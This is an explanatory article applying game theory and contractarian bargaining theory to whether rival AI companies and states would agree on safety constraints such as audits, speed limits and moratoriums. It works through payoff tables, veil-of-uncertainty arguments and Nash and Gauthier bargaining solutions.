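# Would self-interested AI developers and states agree on shared safety constraints?

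## The question and the games used to study it

Companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The United States and China use AI to compete for military and economic strength. A shared safety constraint is a limit on building or using AI that several rivals accept together, such as outside audits, a ban on certain uses, or a moratorium. Economists, philosophers and security analysts use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to study whether purely self-interested rivals would accept such limits.

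The question has three parts: whether self-interested rivals would agree to any constraints, which ones they would choose, and when one of them would defect, meaning break or quietly evade a constraint that the others still keep. Answering one part does not settle the others. For example, two rivals can both want an agreement and sign it, yet each can still gain by cheating on it.

### The actors and what self-interest means

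OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the American companies at the frontier, the leading edge of AI capability. China has its own developers, such as Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. Models of rivalry between states usually have two players, the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, defend that simplification because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. They also concede that treating the United States as one player leaves out the incentives of its governing party, which faces a presidential election every four years and may choose staying in office over the country's long-term interests.

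In these models, a self-interested actor values only its own payoff. This is a modelling assumption, not a description of any real person or firm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes up the question after company leaders called in September 2026 for slower frontier development. It models two firms that maximise profit and give weight to a disaster only because it would end their profits for good, ignoring any harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted some of that harm would find restraint easier to sustain, so the assumption makes for a demanding test of whether firms would hold back.

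Roussel and colleagues take a state's self-interest to mean mainly survival, prosperity and position in the international system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish self-interest from a moral case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks. Someone might believe, for example, that the world would be better off if a democracy developed AGI first. That belief can drive a race as strongly as self-interest can. Good intentions alone do not rule out the traps described below, because two actors with different ideas of the good can obstruct each other as thoroughly as two selfish ones.

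### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an actor, counting everything the actor cares about. The concept doesn't require a human mind; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as things theorists want to apply it to. A best response is the choice that gives an actor its highest payoff, given what the other actor does.

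An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when every actor's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody can gain by changing course alone. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than alone at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would rather they met at the other. An equilibrium can also be disappointing for both parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats equilibria as tools for analysis rather than forecasts, since outside forces may disturb a stable state before anyone observes it.

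An actor makes a commitment by changing its own later options so that others can rely on what it will do. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a party can strengthen its hand by "overtly worsening its own options", in the words of the Nobel Prize announcement. A bare promise to pause doesn't change any payoffs. But if a company gives a third party a deposit that it will lose if it exceeds an agreed limit, cheating becomes worse for the company, and its rival has more reason to believe it will comply.

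### One table, four games

Suppose two rivals each choose once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting the added risk. If both pause, each gets 4. If one races alone, it gets 6 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 3, because they spend more and neither gains a lead.

Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that leaves both actors with nothing, even if only one of them raced. Let q1 be the chance of avoiding disaster if one actor races, and q2 the chance if both do. Both actors' payoffs are then multiplied by q1 if one races and by q2 if both do. Each cell gives the row actor's payoff and then the rival's.

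| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Actor pauses | 4, 4 | 1 × q1, 6 × q1 |
| Actor races | 6 × q1, 1 × q1 | 3 × q2, 3 × q2 |

The numbers are invented. Four choices of q1 and q2 are enough to turn this single table into four well-known games.

| Game | q1 | q2 | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Both race |
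| Chicken | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | One races, the other pauses |
| Stag hunt | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Both pause, or both race |
| Harmony | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Both pause |

The prisoner's dilemma models rivalry without danger. Against a rival that pauses, racing gives 6 and pausing gives 4; against a rival that races, racing gives 3 and pausing gives 1. Racing is the best response either way, so both race and get 3 each when they could have had 4. The name comes from a story, told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. If AI rivals face this game, they would welcome a mutual pause but break it if only promises held it together. They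 would keep it if each had to put down a deposit worth more than 2 and forfeit it by racing, because racing would then give less than 4 against a rival that pauses and less than 1 against one that races.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers steer straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Racing alone still beats a mutual pause, with a payoff of 4.8 against 4. But a second racer lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 20 per cent, so an actor facing a racer gets 0.8 by yielding and only 0.6 by racing. In equilibrium, one side races and the other yields, but each wants the other to yield. Each therefore has a motive to commit to racing early and visibly, though disaster is likely if both do. There is also an equilibrium in which the actors choose at random, each racing with probability 0.8. Both then race 64 per cent of the time, and each has an expected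 payoff of only 1.44.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the AI version, racing alone (3.6) is worse than a mutual pause (4), so neither side wants to race if it trusts the other to pause. An actor that expects its rival to race will race too, since racing then gives it 1.5 and pausing only 0.6. The outcome therefore depends on trust. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is better when 4p + 0.6(1 − p) is greater than 3.6p + 1.5(1 − p), which means p above 9/13, or about 69 per cent. In the simplest version of the game, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, also allows a variant in which hunting hare is worth somewhat more when the other hunts stag, and the table has a strong form of that variant.

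The Harmony game keeps q1 at 0.6 and lowers only q2, so disaster is 90 per cent likely if both sides race. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 4 and racing yields 3.6. If the rival races, pausing yields 0.6 and racing yields 0.3. A selfish actor therefore pauses whatever it expects the other to do, and a treaty would only record what both sides would have done anyway.

Two comparisons distinguish the four games. Pausing is the best response to a pausing rival when 6 × q1 is less than 4, which means q1 is below two-thirds. Pausing is the best response to a racing rival when 3 × q2 is less than q1, which means a second racer cuts the chance of safety to less than a third of what it is with one racer. The danger added by the second racer therefore matters separately from the overall danger of a race.

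Much also depends on counting disaster as zero. That suits a company that can lose only its future profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a state that fears for its survival may rank catastrophe far below ending up with nothing, and Roussel and colleagues let the loss exceed the value of winning. With the same probabilities as before, the chicken example becomes harmony if disaster gives each actor −6, a loss as large as the gain from racing alone safely. The payoff from racing alone falls from 4.8 to 3.6, and against a racer, pausing gives −0.4 while racing gives −4.2.

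### Which game the AI race resembles

News coverage tends to describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) applies the label to both companies and countries, because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, though these premises might seem to favour racing.

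Much of this disagreement is about payoffs, not logic. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If a country's expected extra gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds the shared harm from hasty development, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is greater, it is an equilibrium for both countries to keep the baseline pace, and also for both to accelerate. The model never produces chicken or harmony because it assumes that one accelerating country already causes all of the shared harm, so a second adds no danger. In terms of the table above, q1 equals q2, so racing is always the best response to racing.

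*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also assumes that disaster depends only on whether the winner's system is under control. In its model, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the chance of disaster rises, and becomes a harmony game only when disaster is certain. The author adds in a comment that harmony would cover a wider range of cases if the loser's system could also cause the catastrophe. The possible games therefore depend largely on the factual question of whether a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first.

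Small changes in the estimated prize can also change which game describes the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 4. They doubt that the first state with AGI could dominate the others, so they lower the 4 to 3. Racing and restraint are then equally good against a restrained rival, but racing is still better against a rival that races, so the game remains what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a weak prisoner's dilemma. A slightly lower prize would make it a stag hunt.

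Real rivals are seldom equal, and Roussel and colleagues model this by giving one state a lead. They find four "worlds". Safe Harmony matches the harmony game, Trust matches the stag hunt, and Preemption, where both states race, includes the prisoner's dilemma. In the fourth, Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. As in chicken, one side pauses and the other races, but here the difference in strength determines which side does which.

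*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.1, to match entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 of 1,612 entries as involving real interaction between several actors, and matched each of those to about three games on average. The researchers had told the model to be inclusive, which raises the average. Even so, the result suggests that a the description of a risk alone may not be enough to identify which game it is.

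All these tables reduce years of development to one or two choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full pace, and can change speed at any moment in response to the other. Besides racing or stopping, the firms can therefore pace development, which means slowing it so that safety work can keep up, without ending it for good.

### The constraints and the five answers

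"Pause" in the worked table can stand for keeping any agreed limit, and the limits under discussion differ greatly in what they ask of an actor:

- Disclosure: rivals tell one another what their systems can do, including systems they have built but not released.
- Audits and safety standards: outsiders test systems, and developers take set precautions, with no direct cap on capability.
- Banned uses: rivals give up particular applications, such as drones that kill without human confirmation.
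- Speed limits: rivals pace development to match progress in safety.
- Moratoriums: rivals stop one kind of development, such as superintelligence, until they have met agreed conditions.

A rule requiring two weeks of testing risks little of a company's lead, while a moratorium can risk all of it. The same two rivals may therefore be in a harmony game over one constraint and a prisoner's dilemma over another.

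There are five competing answers to the question. The first is that rivals would accept common rules before anyone knows who will lead, because each might end up behind. The second is that rivals who know their relative strength would bargain, and the terms would reflect what each could expect without a deal. The third is that self-interest leads to racing, whatever the parties say they want. The fourth is that restraint is in each party's self-interest if a disaster would harm them all. The fifth is that agreements last only where the parties can detect and punish cheating.

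## First answer: they would agree while nobody knows who will lead

A self-interested developer that is sure of winning has little reason to accept limits that reduce what it wins, but one that is unsure has to consider how the limits would affect it if it won and if it lost.

The first answer comes from the contractarian tradition in philosophy and economics, which judges rules by whether the people who live under them would agree to them. Its main thinkers wrote about democratic constitutions and justice within a society, not about AI, so the applications to AI developers below extend their reasoning and use invented numbers.

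### Choosing rules under uncertainty

In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked why anyone would accept collective decisions that will sometimes go against them. They answered that it is in your interest to agree in advance to a rule that occasionally hurts you if you expect to gain from it overall. The people in their theory may be egoists, altruists or a mixture. Buchanan and Tullock add that "group" could replace "individual" throughout without much effect on the results, which makes it easier to apply the theory to companies and states.

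The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, distinguishes choosing rules from later making particular decisions under them. When people choose the rules, they can't tell whether they will win or lose a given later decision, and each expects to do both at times. Even someone who cares only about themselves therefore has little reason to want a rule that favours one faction. This situation is now called the veil of uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock compare it to players discussing the rules before a game. No player knows which rule will help them in a particular round, so they all want the rules that make the best game for the average player.

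Buchanan and Tullock also list six conditions for someone to push successfully for a biased rule. The person must foresee which issues will come up, foresee how the fair rule would settle some of them, dislike some of those results, and know of another rule that would do better. The gain on those issues must exceed any losses the biased rule causes elsewhere, and everyone else must agree to the rule. They think that the first four conditions often hold, but that weighing the gains against the losses takes something close to omniscience, and that unanimous agreement requires the consent of the people who would lose. Suppose an AI developer wanted to reserve advanced training for companies that already own a certain number of chips. It would have to be confident of staying above that threshold, and its rivals below the threshold would have to agree.

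People behind this veil would want different voting rules for different decisions. They would demand near-unanimity for later decisions that could impose severe losses on them, such as the confiscation of property, even though reaching it takes more time and bargaining. For routine matters they would accept a smaller majority. By the same reasoning, AI developers might let a joint body update testing standards by majority vote but insist on near-unanimity before it could halt a company's training runs.

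In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan argued that the more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for people to predict how it will affect them. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk subsidies, for example, but might support a lasting rule against political interference with any price. They also thought that uncertainty makes people focus on avoiding disaster. Almost nobody would agree to a lottery whose winner could imprison anyone at will, even if everyone had the same chance of winning. An AI race that gave its winner unchecked power over the losers would be a lottery of this kind. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the book, accepts that uncertainty greatly widens the scope for agreement on rules, but leaves open whether this is enough to make unanimity a workable standard.

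### Impartial choices by self-interested people

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to explain moral judgement. Mongin (2001) recounts in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that an impartial judgement about a society is the preference a person would have if they knew nothing about their own position in it. He treated that ignorance as an equal chance of being anyone. The prospect of joining a society of n members with well-being levels u1, u2, …, un is then worth (u1 + u2 + … + un)/n, the average. A person who cares only about their own prospects will therefore choose the society with the highest average well-being, as a utilitarian would.

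Mongin separates two steps in this argument, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances, and finds the second especially easy to criticise. Knowing nothing about your position doesn't give you a reason to think every position equally likely. If people may assign different probabilities, each gets a different formula for ranking societies, and they no longer share the utilitarian conclusion. AI developers could easily assign different probabilities, because several may each believe they are the most likely to win.

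Harsanyi added in 1955 that the person choosing should also imagine having the tastes of whoever they turn out to be. A real company, however, keeps its own aims and is unsure only of its rank. Its situation is closer to the one in the economist William Vickrey's 1945 argument, where people choose between economies without knowing what income they will have in each.

The philosopher John Rawls placed his parties behind a thicker veil. In his "original position", people choose principles of justice for their society behind a veil of ignorance that hides their personal characteristics and even their idea of a good life (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). They take no interest in one another's interests, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition) Rawls denies that the theory is egoistic. He argues that disinterest combined with the veil "achieves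 much the same purpose as benevolence", because someone who could turn out to be anybody has to take everybody's good into account. He prefers this combination to assuming benevolent people with full knowledge, partly because a theorist would then have to specify how strong their benevolence is.

The parties in Rawls's original position are individuals, whom he treats as heads of families or as members of a continuing family line. But his list of possible variations includes states, churches and other corporate bodies as the parties, and the law of nations as what they agree on. So his framework leaves room for a version in which companies or governments choose common limits.

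Harsanyi and Rawls describe the veil as a thought experiment. A company that knows it is ahead has no selfish reason to think as if it didn't know, and it hasn't consented to a rule just because it would have done so in ignorance. Buchanan and Tullock instead describe uncertainty that people really have when they choose rules. Only their version supports a prediction that self-interested rivals would sign, and that prediction fails if the rivals already know where they stand. Harsanyi and Rawls are more useful for working out which limits the rivals would choose if they were truly uncertain.

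### Acts with modest gains and ruinous losses

The economist Dennis Mueller applied the veil to particular acts. In *Constitutional Rights* (1991), he considered people who must decide whether to protect or forbid an act before they know whether they will want to perform it or be among those it harms. In *The Importance of Uncertainty in a Two-Stage Theory of Constitutions* (2001), he let them allow, compel or ban the act, and studied how the outcome depends on the kind of uncertainty they face.

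Suppose ten people know that one of them will want to practise an unpopular religion, but not which one. Practising it would add 30 to that person's welfare, and the annoyance would take 2 from each of the other nine. Behind the veil, each person has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 30 and a nine-in-ten chance of losing 2, an expected gain of 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, so all ten vote to protect the practice. Once they knew their roles, nine would vote to ban it, so they have a reason to write the protection into the rules in advance.

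Now suppose the act brings the actor only 5 but carries a 2 per cent chance of making each of the others lose 100. The expected value behind the veil is 0.5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3, so everyone votes to forbid the act, although it would probably do no harm. In general, if the actor gains b and each of k other people faces a chance q of losing L, the group will forbid the act when b is less than k × q × L. The group will therefore forbid even an act that is unlikely to do harm if the possible loss is large enough or falls on enough people.

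The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose that one of four developers will get the chance to skip a safety test and gain 5 by releasing its product early. Skipping the test has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident in which each of the four loses 100, perhaps because governments shut down the industry. Before anyone knows who will get the chance, each developer expects 5/4 − 2 = −0.75 if the test can be skipped, so all four would make it compulsory. The developer that gets the chance expects 5 − 2 = 3 and would rather skip the test.

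Developers who don't know who will lead would forbid risky shortcuts with small rewards, but they would still allow ordinary competition for customers. Suppose releasing a better product earns one developer 30 and costs each of its three rivals 5 in lost sales. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one that releases it, each has an expected gain of 7.5 − 3.75 = 3.75, so all four would want to keep the right to release it.

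### Four developers choose whether to race

A broader constraint also changes how the rewards of AI are shared. Suppose four developers can either race or accept a constraint that lowers the chance of disaster and narrows the winner's advantage. In a disaster, all four get nothing.

| | Leader's prize | Each follower's prize | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff behind the veil | Known leader expects | Known follower expects |
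|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 20 | 30% | 28 | 70 | 14 |
| Constraint | 70 | 30 | 5% | 38 | 66.5 | 28.5 |

Before anyone knows who will lead, each developer has a one-in-four chance of leading. Racing is worth 0.7 × (100 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 28 to each developer, and the constraint is worth 0.95 × (70 + 30 + 30 + 30)/4 = 38, so all four accept the constraint. The prizes add up to 160 in both cases, so the whole gain of 10 comes from the lower chance of disaster.

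Once the developers know their positions, the leader refuses the constraint because it expects 70 from racing and 66.5 from the constraint. The followers accept it, since each expects 14 from racing and 28.5 from the constraint.

The developers could agree even if they had some idea of who will lead. If a developer believes it will lead with probability p, it expects 14 + 56p from racing and 28.5 + 38p from the constraint. The constraint is better as long as p is below 14.5/18, or about 81 per cent, so a developer that thinks it has a 60 or 70 per cent chance of leading would still sign. At most one of the four can have a chance above 81 per cent, but two or three could refuse because they overestimate their chances.

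The veil also affects how the developers respond to warnings about danger. A known follower prefers the constraint even if racing is perfectly safe, because 28.5 is more than 20. A known leader accepts the constraint only if it thinks racing has more than a 33.5 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The leader therefore has some reason to suspect that followers who call for caution are trying to catch up. Behind the veil, all four would accept the constraint if they thought racing had more than a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, which is the risk that remains under the constraint.

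### Average payoffs and worst cases

These calculations assume that the developers compare expected payoffs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call expected utility the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Under this theory, a developer multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. If the payoffs are sums of money and the developers dislike gambling with money, the constraint appeals to them even more because it also narrows the gap between winning and losing.

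Rawls uses a different rule, called maximin, as a guide to what people would choose in the original position. It ranks each option by its worst possible outcome and ignores how likely that outcome is. He illustrates it with three decisions, each with three possible results in hundreds of dollars: −7, 8 or 12 for the first; −8, 7 or 14 for the second; and −5, 6 or 8 for the third. Under maximin, the third is best because its worst result is the least bad. If all three results were equally likely, the third decision would average only 3, compared with about 4.3 for each of the others.

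In the four-developer example, strict maximin ranks racing and the constraint equally, since either could leave everyone with nothing. Suppose the developers add a third option, a moratorium that gives each of them 25 with no risk of disaster. Developers following maximin would choose the moratorium, even though its expected value of 25 is lower than the 28 from racing and the 38 from the constraint.

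*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) argued that maximin is irrational as a general rule. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. A follower of maximin must take the dull job however safe the flight is. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when the option it selects has roughly the highest expected utility.

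Rawls himself says that maximin is not a suitable guide to most uncertain choices. He thinks it becomes plausible when three conditions hold together: the chooser can't estimate the probabilities reliably, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. AI rivals might meet the first condition, because nobody has a long record of advanced AI systems from which to calculate the chance of a disaster, and the third, because a state could regard its own destruction as unacceptable. The second condition fits companies poorly, since a company racing to dominate its market cares about more than a secure minimum.

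The two rules can still agree if disaster is bad enough. Suppose disaster gives each developer a payoff of −D instead of zero. The constraint is then worth 38 − 0.05D behind the veil, and the moratorium is still worth 25. Once D exceeds 260, a developer that maximises expected value also prefers the moratorium. The 2021 paper *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* tries to explain why rational people's intuitions lean towards maximin-like principles in some situations that mix conflict with cooperation, including the original position.

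Rawls's concern for the worst-off also affects how rivals would divide the prize. Suppose the constraint still carried a 5 per cent risk, but each of the four developers received 40, instead of 70 for the leader and 30 for each of the others. Behind the veil, the expected payoff would still be 38, so a developer that considers only averages would be indifferent. A developer that worries about coming last would prefer equal shares. But equal shares would be harder to sustain once the leader was known, because the leader would expect 38 from them and 70 from racing. It would give up 32 by cooperating, compared with 3.5 under the original constraint.

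### How uncertain the lead is

The lead among AI companies changes hands. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. If xAI had signed a common rule as the leader in July, it would have lost the lead within weeks.

Frequent turnover matters because Buchanan and Tullock limit their argument to people equal enough that no permanent coalition among them can expect to dominate. They write that a dominant group in power would never choose, on purely economic grounds, to give weaker groups an equal part in government. Their theory can still cover very unequal groups so long as people can move between them. By that standard, the chance of losing today's lead matters more than its size.

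A public index is only a rough guide to that chance, because it compares models that outsiders can test, while each company also knows about its own unreleased systems. Leading by a few points may bring some customers and publicity, but the advantage that companies are racing to win could depend on computing power, money or secret research. Companies near the top of an index may therefore have very different long-run odds of winning. Rivalry between states can also be more uneven, as in the models by Roussel and colleagues that give one state a head start.

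Disclosure is one of the proposed constraints, but rivals who disclose their capabilities before they agree on limits may discover who is ahead and lose their reason to agree. In a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, discussed under the third answer, more information about capabilities can also increase the danger. Rivals whose agreement depends on not knowing who will lead would do better to settle the limits first and disclose afterwards.

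### When the veil lifts

Even a rule that everyone accepted in ignorance may not last once they know their positions. In the four-developer example, the leader can gain 3.5 by leaving the constraint and returning to a race, even after signing. Rawls avoids this problem by assuming that his parties will keep whatever they agree to and won't make agreements they know they can't keep. He acknowledges that people in everyday life know their situation and can exploit it, and he relies on a sense of justice to motivate them there. A purely self-interested developer has no sense of justice.

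One reply is that the developers could anticipate this. Before they know who will lead, each expects to gain 10 from the constraint, so each has a reason to put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Any deposit above 3.5 would stop the eventual leader from leaving, provided that someone can detect the breach and withhold the money.

Another reply is that when a rule lasts a long time, its members can remain uncertain about who will lead later, even after one of them has taken the lead. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of staying ahead from one quarter of a year to the next, and the other three are equally likely to replace it. Today's leader then has about an 81.3 per cent chance of leading in two quarters and a 73.8 per cent chance in three. If the prizes in the example go to whoever leads at the later date, today's leader would refuse the constraint if that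 date is two quarters away but accept it if it is three.

The political scientist Oran Young made a similar case for international regimes, which are standing rules that states accept in areas such as fisheries or pollution. In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), he argued that states often can't tell how these rules will affect their interests over time, which encourages them to look for terms that are fair to everyone.

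Fisheries and pollution agreements can run for decades, with many chances for fortunes to change. AI may offer fewer. If the leader can use its systems to speed up its own research, each advance could make the next one easier and its lead harder to overturn. With a 99 per cent chance of staying ahead each quarter, the leader in the example would refuse the constraint even if the prizes were five years away.

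## Second answer: they would bargain from known strength

In the four-developer example, a developer sure of its lead refuses the constraint because accepting would leave it 3.5 worse off. But each of the three followers would gain 14.5, and they could give some of that gain to the leader. On this view, rivals can make a deal without a veil of uncertainty if every party prefers the terms to no deal.

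### A first contract to disarm

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described life without government as a war of all against all, which gives everyone a reason to obey a government that can end it. A guide to James Buchanan's work from Essential Scholars (2023) traces his theory of the social contract to this idea. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan dropped the assumption of uncertainty that he and Tullock had relied on in their earlier book. "We start from here, from where we are," he wrote. He wanted to show that self-interested people could agree on a system of rights even if they were unequal and expected to stay that way.

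The book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, begins with two people on an island without law. Each can produce food, guard it, or steal from the other, and the two settle into a Nash equilibrium. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. It is the disagreement point, or what each person gets if they reach no agreement. At that point, both people spend effort on theft and defence that they could have spent on producing food.

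Their first contract is therefore mutual disarmament, in which each gives up some attack and defence if the other does the same. Neither has to accept that the other has a right to what it holds. Two AI developers could likewise agree to stop skipping safety tests without agreeing that the one in front deserves its lead.

Disarmament alone won't satisfy someone who is better off in conflict. A skilled thief on poor land may live better by stealing than by farming in peace. Buchanan argues that the productive neighbour must then hand over some goods or land before the thief will respect property. The neighbour can still gain, because he or she keeps everything produced afterwards. The leading developer is in the thief's position, so the followers have to offer it something in return for signing.

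### Dividing the gain

Racing gives the four developers a total of 70 + 3 × 14 = 112. The constraint gives them 152, so an agreement creates a surplus of 40.

| | Racing | Constraint, no payments | Constraint, equal split of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 70 | 66.5 | 80 |
| Each follower | 14 | 28.5 | 24 |
| Total | 112 | 152 | 152 |

If the followers share the cost equally, any total payment between 3.5 and 43.5 leaves all four developers better off than racing. Self-interest rules out payments outside that range but doesn't determine which payment within it the developers would agree on.

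In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the leader gains x and each follower gains y, the developers maximise x × y³, subject to x + 3y = 40, and each developer gains 10. The leader ends up with 80 and each follower with 24, which requires a side payment of 4.5 from each follower.

Nash derived this rule from a few conditions. The parties don't settle on an agreement if another would make them all better off, and parties in identical positions get identical results. Changing the scale on which someone measures their payoff doesn't affect the agreement, and neither does removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen.

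Behind the veil, all four developers started from the same expected payoff of 28, and each expected to gain 10 from the constraint. When they know their strength, each still gains 10, but from very unequal starting points, so the leader keeps its full advantage of 56 over each follower.

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) used a different rule, minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving anyone else worse off than with no deal. The leader claims 70 + 40 = 110 and each follower claims 14 + 40 = 54. A party's relative concession is the amount it gives up from its claim, divided by the difference between its claim and its disagreement payoff. With an equal split, the leader's relative concession is (110 − 80)/40 = 0.75, and each follower's is (54 − 24)/40 = 0.75. Any other division would raise someone's relative concession above 0.75, so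 Gauthier's rule gives the same answer as Nash's.

David Braybrooke (2010) points out in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* that equal relative concessions leave bargainers with equal relative advantages. Here, each developer gets a quarter of the most it could have gained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier gave up the bargaining framework in 2013 but still recommended the outcome that makes the smallest of these proportionate gains as large as possible.

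The two rules can give different results when something limits side payments. Suppose a leader and a single follower can gain 40 between them, but competition law caps payments so that the leader can gain at most 10. Nash's solution gives the leader 10 and the follower 30, because 10 × 30 is the largest product available. Gauthier's rule gives them 8 and 32, so that each gets four-fifths of the most it could have gained, which is 10 for the leader and 40 for the follower.

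The outcome also depends on who counts as a party. If the three followers bargain as a single bloc, Nash's solution splits the surplus equally between the leader and the bloc. The leader then gets 90 and each follower about 20.7, so the followers do worse than if they negotiated separately. They would gain from forming a bloc only if it improved what they could get without a deal, for instance by letting them pool their computing power.

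Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people think Nash's rule produces good compromises. They asked American adults to choose between three proposals from an imagined health department, each affecting three groups of equal size. One proposal would save one group $1 per medical visit and the other two $101 each. Another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the equal one has a far higher product, 132,651 against 10,201.

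When the two rules pointed to different proposals, participants who saw only the numbers chose the one with the highest product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the highest sum in 37. With charts to help them, they chose the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses. But the participants had nothing at stake, and every group started from the same position. The experiment shows that people like balanced compromises, not that they would approve of a split such as 80 and 24, which preserves an existing advantage, or that a follower would accept one.

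### Threats and the people who have none

Because these rules start from the disagreement point, a party can gain by making that point worse for others. Suppose the leader controls a supply of chips and can cut each follower's payoff from racing from 14 to 8 without lowering its own payoff. The total without a deal falls to 94 and the surplus rises to 58. An equal split of the surplus now gives each follower 22.5 and the leader 84.5, which is 4.5 more than the leader would get without the threat, even though it never carries the threat out.

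Rawls dismissed this way of settling terms as "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier tried to avoid it by restricting the starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his bargainers know their own strengths, but nobody may use an advantage gained by making others worse off. Otherwise, he thought, the losers would have little reason to keep the agreement. Under this restriction, the leader's threat over chips wouldn't count. Some of its 70 might not count either, since its racing exposes the followers to disaster. But a self-interested leader would accept the restriction only if it believed the followers would break a deal made under threat.

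Threats also work only if the parties agree about how strong each party is. In his fifth chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan notes that the terms of a contract depend on the differences that exist between people or "that are thought to exist". Suppose two of the four developers each believe they are the leader and expect 70 from racing. The four then demand at least 70 + 70 + 14 + 14 = 168, but the constraint provides only 152. No side payments can satisfy all of them, even though they would all gain from the constraint if they knew who was really the leader.

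At the extreme, Buchanan describes a contract that resembles slavery. If some people are strong enough to seize nearly everything that others produce, the weak may agree to work for them in return for slightly more than they could keep by fighting. A bargain can therefore be brutal even if it benefits everyone who signs it. Buchanan included this case to make his theory fully general, not to recommend it.

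People who can neither help nor harm the bargainers get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those whom this kind of theory might exclude. In an agreement among AI developers, the outsiders would include most of the people an AI disaster could hurt. The developers' totals of 112 and 152 leave out harm to the public. If the same constraint let the four companies raise prices and took 100 from their customers, the companies would still sign it to gain 40.

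Outsiders can enter the bargain if they have something to offer or withhold. A country without an AI industry might control electricity, minerals or a large market, and voters can threaten companies with regulation. Future generations have nothing to offer or withhold. A party that cared about them could make protecting them a condition of signing, but a purely self-interested party wouldn't.

### Sharing the prize

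The simplest side payment is a share of future profits. In the example, each follower would owe the leader 4.5 in expected value. If the followers pay only when the industry avoids disaster, which happens 95 per cent of the time under the constraint, each would have to promise about 4.7 of its prize of 30.

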